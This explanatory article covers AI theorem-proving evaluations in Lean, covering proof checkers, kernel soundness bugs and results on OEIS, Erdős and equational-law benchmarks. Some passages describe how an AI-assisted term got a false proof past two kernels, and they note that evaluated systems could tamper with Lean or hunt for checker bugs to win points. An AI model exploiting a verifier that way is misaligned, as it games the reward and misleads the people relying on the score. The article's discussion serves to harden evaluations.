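Once the two targets are fixed, the checker has to decide whether a submission proves one of them. In an ordinary Lean project nobody enforces this, because the author of the proof also writes the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, looked at about 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

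In a prove-or-disprove test, the test-maker keeps a trusted copy of the statement. SafeVerify is an open-source checker based on an older tool by Lean's developers. The older tool certifies only that a file's contents are sound, while SafeVerify also makes sure that the file proves the right theorem. Comparator does the same job and comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. As Adamczewski and Adamczewski and Bloom describe them, both have four main requirements:

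- The submitted theorem must have exactly the same statement as the trusted copy. An equivalent wording doesn't count, so a system that has shown "some prime is not odd" still has to convert this into the exact form of the negation, which usually takes a line or two.
- Every definition that the statement depends on must be identical as well. Otherwise a submission could come with its own meaning of "prime".
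- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` says that two statements that imply each other are equal, `Quot.sound` is for treating related objects as the same, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. This also excludes `sorry`, which Lean records internally as an extra axiom, and a shortcut called `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel.
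- The entire submission must pass through a fresh copy of the kernel. The checker ignores whatever Lean reported on the system's own machine.

The fresh copy matters because the systems being tested have full control over the machine they work on and could alter Lean or Mathlib there. Only the text of the proof leaves that machine. Adamczewski used three isolated containers without network access, one for the system's work, one for compiling the proof and one for checking it with SafeVerify. Compiling has its own container because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles.

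The choice of checker made little difference when Adamczewski compared SafeVerify and Comparator on Claude Opus 4.8's submissions for the 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open*. SafeVerify had accepted 147 solutions. Comparator rejected five of them because the Lean formalizations of those conjectures had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. This reduced the total to 144 and the score from 30% to 29%, a change smaller than the score's statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points. The next version of the benchmark will use Comparator anyway.

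### When both sides pass

If a checker accepts both a proof and a disproof of the same item, something is broken. The first thing to check is the negation. If someone negated only the conclusion, and the hypotheses contradict each other, both targets are easy to prove. If the second target is ¬ applied to the entire statement, the fault must lie in the kernel or the checker.

This alarm is reliable but not very sensitive, as a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture showed in July 2026. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", written with the help of AI, on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Nobody has a proof of the conjecture, so there was no contradiction to notice. In a prove-or-disprove test, the "disproof"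 could have counted as a resolved item.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. The kernel has to process definitions of nested types, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. It rewrites these into a simpler form, and in some cases a part of the definition dropped out before the kernel had checked it. An invalid term in that place could make the kernel accept a proof of False. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan boiled the "disproof" down to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The bug was a programming mistake, and the underlying logic was sound. An ordinary proof couldn't have triggered it by accident, since Lean's normal input route catches the invalid term. It took a program that passed definitions directly to the kernel.

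Comparator's fresh replay didn't help, because the fresh kernel had the same bug. It had helped a week earlier against a different kernel bug. According to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July, Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find that bug, which only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so it was not affected.

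The obvious safeguard is a second kernel by a different author. The best-known one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but a week-old version of it also accepted the Collatz "disproof". That version checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the "disproof" used an invalid term constructed to get past both kernels. Someone had already reported and fixed the nanoda bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

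In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against the whole approach. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find, when your car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either.

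de Moura draws the opposite conclusion: the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. There is also better evidence on this than a single incident. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. That doesn't quite answer Paulson, since these were bugs that someone went looking for and not false proofs that had slipped through, but it does suggest that the two kernels mostly fail in different places. An up-to-date second kernel therefore seems well worth running, and Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

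It's less clear how much this threatens benchmarks. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, because AI models had become good at finding them. But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. That is reassuring about past scores but less so about future ones, since a system that earns points only for accepted proofs has an incentive to look for such bugs, especially on the hardest items.

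Lean's developers have responded by adding kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean comes with four extra kernels, including nanoda, and that a single command rechecks a project with all of them. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler, which may have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm, so a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both versions.

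Rechecking proofs takes little compute compared with finding them. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Adamczewski has published the accepted proofs from *OEIS Open*, so anyone can run them through the new kernels without repeating the AI runs.

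## What have evaluations on open conjectures found?

In 2026, three projects gave AI systems fixed lists of open conjectures in Lean. The best results range from 2.5% to 44%, largely because some lists are much harder than others:

| Date | Items | Who chose them | Best system | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| May | 353 Erdős statements | volunteers who wrote them in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) |
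| August | the same 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) |
| August | 100 of the 492 | random draw | Claude Fable 5 | 44 (44%) |
| September | 68 Erdős conjectures | Thomas Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) |

### The first large run

Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from 2,649 open conjectures in the OEIS, the database of integer sequences. They asked the language model Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial and interesting, weren't famous, and looked like good candidates for automated proof. An agent based on Gemini then translated these into Lean. Eight stopped working after a Lean upgrade, leaving 492.

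Gemini left out the famous problems and favoured ones that an AI might be able to solve, so no success rate on this list generalises to open conjectures as a whole, or even to the rest of the OEIS.

To guard against bad translations, the system also had to prove "test lemmas", which check that the Lean definition of a sequence produces the first few terms listed in the OEIS. For the Fibonacci numbers, one such lemma might be that the sixth term is 8. These lemmas catch a wrong definition of the sequence, but not a mistake in translating the conjecture about it.

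The system, AlphaProof Nexus, works on *proof sketches*, Lean files that compile but still have `sorry` in some places. It repeats a cycle:

1. A copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro takes a sketch and edits it, up to 90 times. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any error messages.
2. The model can hand the remaining gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs step by step. AlphaProof sends back a proof of the gap, a disproof of it, or a report that it failed.
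3. The edited sketch goes into a shared pool. A half-finished proof has no objective score, so a cheaper model compares seven sketches at a time and ranks them by how plausible, clear and novel they are. The rankings become ratings like those of chess players.
4. The next cycle starts from a highly rated sketch, or sometimes from one that the system has rarely tried.

Several copies do this in parallel until one of them produces a sketch with no gaps that passes SafeVerify.

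Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits in base 3 and base 4, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof work together. Gemini set the answer to `False` and split the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the main one. Gemini then divided that claim into smaller steps: finding a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are close together, then bounding the gaps between the sums at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every part.

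The system resolved 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, or 9%. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a conjecture only after someone had checked by hand that the Lean version was correct and that nobody had proved it before.

They also ran the system on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had written in Lean by early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 cycles per statement. The system resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

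One of the nine is the first part of problem 12, which Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970. It asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must also be fairly dense, with at least some fixed multiple of √N members up to any large N. AlphaProof Nexus built such a set from widely separated blocks, each with its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of the block's prime, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by it. No member a can then divide the sum of two larger members b and c. If b or c is in a later block than a, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime for a's block, so a can't divide it. If all three are in the same block, they are so close together that b + c falls strictly between 2a and 3a, so a can't divide it in this case either.

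Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Two others remain open because the system settled only parts of one and a variant of the other. The result for the seventh depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The cost of a few hundred dollars covers only the successful searches, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which of the 353 statements were tractable was itself a major expense.

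Afterwards they tested how much of this machinery was necessary. A basic agent, with no AlphaProof and no shared pool, just let Gemini edit a file and read Lean's error messages. With 100 independent attempts per statement, it also proved all nine. On two of the harder problems it cost two to five times as much as the full system, but on the others it was about twice as cost-efficient. The same agent with smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, and neither did AlphaProof alone. So the strength of the language model seems to have mattered more than the machinery around it. (The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved. Nobody tried the basic agent on the other 344.)

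### A simple agent on the same conjectures

Adamczewski tested that idea on a larger scale with *OEIS Open*, which uses the same 492 conjectures. The agent is a language model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining time and money. It can use Python, a computer algebra system, and Lean with Mathlib, but not the internet. It works until SafeVerify accepts a submission or the budget runs out. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $50 and 72 hours.

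Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus.

Adamczewski takes this as support for giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them. That may be right, but the models were also newer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, which is a long time in this field. The counting also differed. Adamczewski accepted the Lean statements as they were and didn't review the resolved ones by hand, so some of the 147 may be resolutions of faulty statements.

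Adamczewski ran a cleaner test of elaborate agents by keeping the model fixed. The test used *OEIS Open Lite*, a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the budget raised to $200. One variant of the agent could search 476,000 mathematics papers. Another could delegate work to copies of itself, keep permanent notes and maintain a to-do list. Neither helped. Across the three versions of the agent, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28% or 29%. With only 100 conjectures, a gain of two or three points would be easy to miss, but a large one would have shown up.

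With the simple agent, scores on the Lite set ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the newest models tested, and they led the previous generation by only a few points.

#### What a resolution costs

A successful attempt on the full set cost $6 on average with GPT-5.5, $9 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 with Opus 4.8. The AlphaProof Nexus team estimated about $10 for theirs.

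These averages leave out the cost of failed attempts. Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures. If all of those attempts ran to the $50 limit, they cost $17,250, compared with about $1,470 for the 147 successes. The total cost would then be about $127 per resolved conjecture, which is still cheap for an answer to an open question but nearly 13 times the average for successful attempts.

#### How open is an open conjecture?

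Most of these conjectures had probably received very little attention, and a conjecture can stay open for ten years simply because nobody has spent much time on it. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, who has posed many conjectures, proposed 37% of those in the set. For 47%, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Citations are a rough measure of attention, because a paper can cite a sequence without discussing the conjecture about it.

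Some open conjectures turned out to be easy. Felix Fröhlich conjectured in 2019 that 43 is the largest number that has at most two different digits in any base from 3 up. In base 4, for example, 43 is 223. A model proved the conjecture for $5. It checked the numbers from 44 to 288 by computer, then showed that any larger number has three different digits in at least one of four bases near its square root.

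Other conjectures needed serious mathematics. Aspen Meissner conjectured in 2025 that if you divide each of 1², 2², …, n² by n and add up the remainders, the total is never more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. Claude Fable 5 spent $86 on this simple-looking conjecture and used Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, which are standard tools of analytic number theory.

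So a score of 30% or 44% mixes easy and hard conjectures in unknown proportions. These scores show that language models can settle hundreds of OEIS questions without human help, but not whether they can settle questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer.

### Problems that mathematicians have tried to solve

*FrontierMath Erdős* was designed to test that. Thomas Bloom started collecting Erdős's problems for his own use in early 2023 and put them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI labs began treating the site as an informal benchmark in early 2026. Bloom had criticized this because the problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

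Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, asked Bloom to choose the problems. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked those he considered the most difficult and interesting. His criterion was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He selected 68 conjectures from 65 problems. The *Formal Conjectures* collection already had 50 of them in Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

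The list leaves out problems that AI had already solved, such as the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. Because these were excluded, the 68 problems in the benchmark are somewhat harder than a random sample of Erdős's best problems.

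Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The agent had the paper archive and the delegation and memory features. They hadn't helped on *OEIS Open*, but Adamczewski and Bloom thought future models might use them better. Comparator checked the submissions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

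Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 44% and 43% on *OEIS Open Lite* with $200 per conjecture, but they scored zero on Bloom's problems with $300. Bloom's problems are much harder, since the small differences between the agents used in the two evaluations can't explain such a drop.

Astra resolved two conjectures and Fable 5 resolved none, which is a small difference. If Fable 5 had a 3% chance of resolving each item, it would still resolve none about 13% of the time. But Astra's two successes don't look like luck, since it resolved both conjectures again in every later attempt.

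#### Problem 74: colouring a graph

Astra disproved #74, the conjecture described earlier about graphs in which any finite piece with n points can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) lines. It showed that such a graph never needs more than three colours if f grows slowly enough.

A graph can be coloured with two colours unless it contains a loop with an odd number of points. If you alternate red and blue around such a loop, the last point gets the same colour as its neighbour, the first. Astra's argument starts with finite graphs. It deletes a few lines at a time to remove longer and longer odd loops, until none are left and two colours are enough. Then it puts the lines back in stages. At each stage it repairs the colouring with a third colour and tightly restricts where that colour appears, so it never needs a fourth. A standard argument extends the result to infinite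 graphs.

The Lean proof shows only that a suitable f exists. The argument seems to work for an f that grows like log n / log log n. For a piece with a million points, that means deleting about five lines, up to a constant factor.

#### Problem 126: primes that divide sums

Astra proved #126, which concerns how few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of n different natural numbers. A prime counts if it divides at least one of the sums. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has the sums 3, 4 and 5, which gives the primes 2, 3 and 5. The set {1, 3, 5} has the sums 4, 6 and 8, which gives only 2 and 3.

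In their first joint paper, in 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the pairwise sums of any n distinct positive integers have, between them, at least a constant times log n different prime factors. Erdős later asked several times for a proof that the minimum grows faster than log n. Astra found a proof, and its strongest version shows that there are at least a constant times √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. The true minimum may be higher, but it can't exceed a constant times n / log n, because the sums of the numbers from 1 to n have only about that many prime factors.

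Astra found three different proofs of #126 over several attempts. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, all three are fairly short and use only elementary methods. It's a little surprising that nobody had found one in the decades since Erdős posed the problem.

#### Problem 1: the disproof that didn't count

Astra also disproved #1 during the benchmark run, but the score doesn't include it.

The problem is about sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the sums 0 through 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't be much smaller than it is with powers of 2. For a set of n numbers, it should always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

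The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Before Astra, the largest number in the best known sets was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, even a millionth, there is a set whose largest number is below it, although the proof doesn't say how many numbers the set must have.

This result was excluded only because it cost more than $300. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to calculate its costs. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt and counted only resolutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. The proof of #126 had cost $247 and the disproof of #74 $218, so both still counted, but the disproof of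 #1 had cost $405.

The correction is imperfect because Astra's display still showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300, so it may have worked less economically. With the right figure, it might have finished #1 in time or found something else.

Including #1 would have raised the score only to 3 of 68, or 4.4%. But the case shows how much the label "unresolved" depends on the budget. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra disproved #1 again and proved two more conjectures, bringing its total to five.

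#### The cost of writing it in Lean

Part of the difficulty is that a system has to express its solution in Lean within the same $300, which can take far more work than finding the solution. In Epoch AI's example, the unit distance problem, the AI's proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't have.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimated the computing costs of recent AI solutions to well-known open problems. Finding a solution cost $110 on average for nine problems with usable data, and writing the solution in Lean cost $940 on average for 49 problems. Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain because the labs publish little relevant data, and a few expensive cases may push up the second average. Even so, it's quite possible that one of the five models found a correct argument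 for some of Bloom's problems but used up its budget while formalizing it.

### Where the list stood in late October

All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026. By 29 October, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark listed 17 of them, a quarter, as solved.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model. According to the benchmark page, the release contained more than 700 proofs, including solutions to many of the 68 problems.

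The 17 include the five that Astra resolved in Epoch's own attempts, so at most 12 were resolved only outside Epoch. None of those 12 counts towards a benchmark score. The page distinguishes between solutions from official runs, those from Epoch's less systematic attempts, and those by anyone else.

None of the models evaluated by the end of October could have seen these solutions in training, because their latest training cutoff was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. If Epoch drops the solved conjectures when it compares newer models, at most 51 will remain, and possibly far fewer if OpenAI or another lab publishes a second batch of solutions.

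### What a fixed list and budget add

A score of 3% is still a concern even though AI is solving famous problems every few weeks, because a list of successes doesn't show how often a system fails. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that people announce successes and not failures, and that the evidence on AI in mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions".

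A fixed list makes the failures visible. AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős results sound like a lot until you know that there were 353 attempts.

The budget also includes the cost of failed attempts. Binder's $110 is the average cost of a successful search. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution on their benchmark costs about $10,000, since each attempt costs $300 and, at a 3% success rate, one success takes more than thirty attempts on average. The two figures come from different models and problems, but a mathematician estimating the cost of trying a new problem needs a figure that includes failed attempts.

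A controlled run also rules out human help. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the first people to solve Erdős problems with public chatbots, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they mentioned that a problem was open. They learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was. A reader of the finished proof couldn't detect this small intervention. In all of Epoch's runs, the agent works alone, and anyone can read the code that runs it.

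Another risk is that a problem listed as open has already been settled, as happened with their first apparent success, on problem 333. Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning 2025, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A fixed list doesn't prevent this by itself, but so many people have studied the problems on Bloom's list that those problems are less likely than the OEIS conjectures to have an overlooked solution.

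Some evidence from outside the benchmarks also has a denominator. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, and found that 95 of the top 300, almost a third, had been resolved since May 2026, mostly by AI or with heavy use of it. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of such problems per year. This is much better evidence of rapid progress than any single announcement, and it fits well with the 17 of 68 on Bloom's list.

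But neither count shows which model could have solved which problem, after how many attempts, or at what price. Binder estimates that OpenAI spent about $2.7 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem alone. For a mathematician with a few hundred dollars and a public model, the 3% is the more useful number. It describes the models of August 2026, though, and Epoch plans to run new ones on the same list as they come out.

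## What happens when the statements are generated by machine in bulk?

The conjectures in these evaluations came from people, who had usually checked some cases and believed the statement. A program can instead generate every statement of a given form, whether or not anyone would believe it. The share of statements that are true, and how hard they are to prove or disprove, then depend on the chosen form.

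The main example is the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024. More than fifty contributors took 4,694 short algebraic laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). This produced 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 statements, with no existing list of answers. The contributors had settled all of them by 14 April 2025. Lean checked a core set of proofs and refutations, and other programs derived the rest from these by simple logic.

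### One implication and one refutation

The laws are about *magmas*. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation need not follow any other rules, so x ◇ y can differ from y ◇ x, and (x ◇ y) ◇ z can differ from x ◇ (y ◇ z). A law is an equation that must hold for all elements. The project's list contains every law that uses ◇ at most four times.

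A practice item from SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition based on the project, asks whether the first of these laws implies the second:

- x = (y ◇ (z ◇ w)) ◇ (u ◇ v)
- x = (y ◇ (z ◇ (w ◇ x))) ◇ z

This implication is easier to prove than it looks, because x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the first law. If we fix the values of the other five letters, the right-hand side equals some element c. By the law, x = c for every x, so c is the only element in the magma. Every equation holds in a magma with one element, so the implication is true.

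Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, gives a simple example of a false implication. Suppose that x ◇ x = x for every x. Does it follow that x ◇ y = y ◇ x? This multiplication table, with the left input in the rows and the right input in the columns, shows that it doesn't:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal gives 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1, so the first law holds. But 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1, so the second fails. A disproof in Lean has to supply the set and the operation. Here the set is `Bool`, whose two elements are `true` and `false`, and the operation returns its left input:

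```lean
theorem not_commutative :
    ¬ ∀ (G : Type) (op : G → G → G),
      (∀ x, op x x = x) → ∀ x y, op x y = op y x := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h Bool (fun a _ => a) (fun _ => rfl) true false
  exact absurd h2 (by decide)
```

The line that starts with `have` derives "true = false" from the claimed implication, and the last line rejects it.

### Why most of the pairs were easy

According to Bolan and colleagues, about 37% of the 22 million statements are true. The list includes 1,496 laws that, like the one above, allow only magmas with one element, though this is often much harder to see. For the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), people first found a proof with the help of a computer. Each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,693 others, which accounts for 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true statements. Among the pairs that start from one of the remaining 3,198 laws, only 7.7% are true,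 so a test-maker who left out the one-element laws would get a much lower share of true statements.

The contributors searched all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements and found that 524 of them were enough to refute over 96% of the false implications. A single table refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it violates, so a table that satisfies 1,000 of the laws and violates the other 3,694 refutes about 3.7 million implications.

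There are far too many larger tables to search, so the contributors tried formulas. One was x ◇ y = x + 7y, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. This operation satisfies the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), because the right-hand side works out to 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the law doesn't imply x = x ◇ x.

The contributors used automated theorem provers for the true statements. These programs predate language models and search systematically for a proof. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that every true implication has a proof consisting of finitely many substitutions. One of the provers, Prover9, can prove everything that a given law on the list implies within a second, except for two laws and their mirror images.

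The statements also depend heavily on each other. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing every product in both laws of a pair doesn't change the answer. With such rules, 10,657 proofs were enough to establish all 8.2 million true statements. A benchmark that counted each true statement separately would credit a system hundreds of times for the same work.

### The pairs that took months

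By 16 October 2024, a few weeks after the launch, the contributors had settled all but 362 of the 22 million statements. Settling the rest took another six months. Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

Some false implications are hard because no finite table refutes them. One example starts from this law:

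x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

It describes a cycle of four steps that leads from x back to x: multiply by z on the right, by y on the left, by z on the right again and by y on the left again. The first step can't send two different elements to the same place, because the later steps have to recover x. In a finite magma, such a step must reach every element. You can therefore begin the cycle at the second step, from any element, and still return to where you began. If x, y and z are all the same element, this gives a second law:

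x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x

So the first law implies the second in every finite magma, but not in every infinite one. For example, on the integers, let x ◇ y be 2x minus half of y, with the half rounded down. The first law holds, but the second fails at x = 1, where its right-hand side is 0.

The contributors also rechecked all the pairs for finite magmas only, where at least 820 more implications hold. One question, along with its mirror image, was still open in December 2025: does x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) imply x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x in every finite magma? Bolan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't. At times they seemed to have proofs that it does, but only because they had entered the question incorrectly into a theorem prover.

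### Bare verdicts and certificates

Tao and Damek Davis organized the two-stage competition with the SAIR Foundation. Stage 1 required only a true-or-false answer for each implication, while Stage 2 also required a proof or a counterexample in Lean.

In Stage 1, contestants wrote a prompt of up to 10 kilobytes to help language models answer. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) tested more than 40 prompts, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On 400 hard pairs, about half of which were true implications, the model got 59.75% right without any help. It recognized 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones, because it answered "true" most of the time. The best prompt raised the score to 79.25%, but on the official evaluation the model did worse with that prompt than without it.

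Bolan and colleagues got much better results with a very different kind of model, a neural network of only 1.34 megabytes trained to read two laws and guess whether the first implies the second. After training on 60% of the pairs, it was right on 99.7% of those it hadn't seen. With 0.1% of the pairs, about 22,000, it was still right on 92.2%. Always guessing "false" would give 63%. It's not clear what patterns the network learned. It can't write proofs, so it would score zero on a prove-or-disprove test of the same statements.

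Stage 2 was such a test. Each entry is a program that has up to an hour per pair of laws to choose "true" or "false" and submit a certificate. For "true", the certificate must prove that every magma satisfying the first law satisfies the second. For "false", it must prove that some magma satisfies the first law but not the second, which is the correct negation. The competition's rules give no partial credit. The organizers did know the answers to the practice items, and half the items in the main practice set are true.

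Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026), in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, built one of the entries. Their program starts with quick searches for counterexamples, then tries quick proofs, then runs slower searches for both. Failure to find a counterexample does not count as evidence that the implication is true. The program found accepted certificates for all 1,889 problems in the public sets without calling a language model.

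Kissas's program solved 199 of the 200 pairs in the official evaluation but tied for only sixth place. It solved the same 199 in a rerun with the language model switched off, typically in about three seconds each. So although the format is right for testing AI, these pairs mostly test how well someone has written a conventional search program.

Kissas then looked for harder pairs. The program solved 197 of 200 true implications whose two sides are many steps apart in the project's network of known results. It did much worse on 821 false implications with no known finite counterexample, nearly all of which provably have none. It solved 147 of them (18%), always using the same ready-made infinite magma or its mirror image.

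About one in 27,000 of the project's statements is of this kind, so a test-maker who drew 200 statements at random would have less than a 1% chance of getting even one.

### Programs that propose conjectures

A language model can write more varied statements than a program that lists equations. In *LeanConjecturer*, OpenAI's o3 received 40 files from Mathlib and wrote variations on their theorems, without proofs. Of the 12,289 statements it produced, 10,950 compiled. A Lean command then filtered out statements that an existing theorem settled immediately, leaving 4,130 that weren't already in Mathlib or in the earlier output. The tactic `aesop` proved 354 of those, which left 3,776.

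Nobody knows how many of the 3,776 statements are true. Some may be very easy to disprove, since the pipeline runs `aesop` on each statement but not on its negation. A statement that `aesop` could refute would still count as non-trivial.

A later step trains a prover on conjectures like these, with a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 for anything else. The prover therefore gets 0 on every false conjecture, even if it finds a counterexample. A prove-or-disprove task would fit best here, because rewarding disproofs too would make the false conjectures useful for training.

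*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* describes a loop in which o3 writes conjectures and then tries to prove them. Each new theorem goes into a library that the model receives as input in the next round. When o3 judges a conjecture unprovable, it returns an empty answer. The simplest change would be to ask for a proof of the negation instead. The library would then gain a theorem from each refuted conjecture, and a wrongly dismissed conjecture would stay listed as unresolved.

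The same work explains why keeping only proved statements favours easy ones. Suppose a model writes a certain theorem with probability s, and an attempt to prove it succeeds with probability r. If the model writes a statement and one proof together, the theorem enters the library with probability s × r. If it writes the statement first and then gets up to N attempts at a proof, the probability is

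s × (1 − (1 − r)^N).

If the model is equally likely to write an easy theorem with r = 0.5 and a hard one with r = 0.02, the easy theorem is 25 times as likely to enter the library with a single attempt. With 16 attempts, it is only 3.6 times as likely.

The experiments are consistent with a bias towards easy theorems when the model writes statement and proof together. With the same budget, that version produced an average of 328 theorems per run, while the version with separate steps produced 106, with longer proofs. The version with separate steps also found the target, a known result in topology that the model couldn't prove unaided, in 5 of 20 runs. The other version never found it. A prove-or-disprove test avoids this bias because it keeps every statement.

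*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) searches for counterexamples before trying to prove anything. The program computes up to 59 quantities for each graph, such as the number of colours it needs, and proposes inequalities between them that hold for every graph in a small table. It then tests these inequalities on about 348,000 graphs, including every connected graph with at most nine points, and uses specialized algorithms to search for further counterexamples. Each counterexample is added to the small table, so the next round of conjectures must be consistent with it. The program also discards inequalities that follow from a list of 559 known relations. After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures were left.

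While *LeanConjecturer* uses `aesop` to remove statements with easy proofs, AutoGraphForge's screening removes those with easy disproofs, so the share of true statements should rise. Any false conjectures among the 6,522 probably have large or unusual counterexamples, and these conjectures would make good items. The program already exports the conjectures to Lean for two AI provers, but as of September 2026 Pastorek had tried the provers only on trivial inequalities, to check that the software worked.

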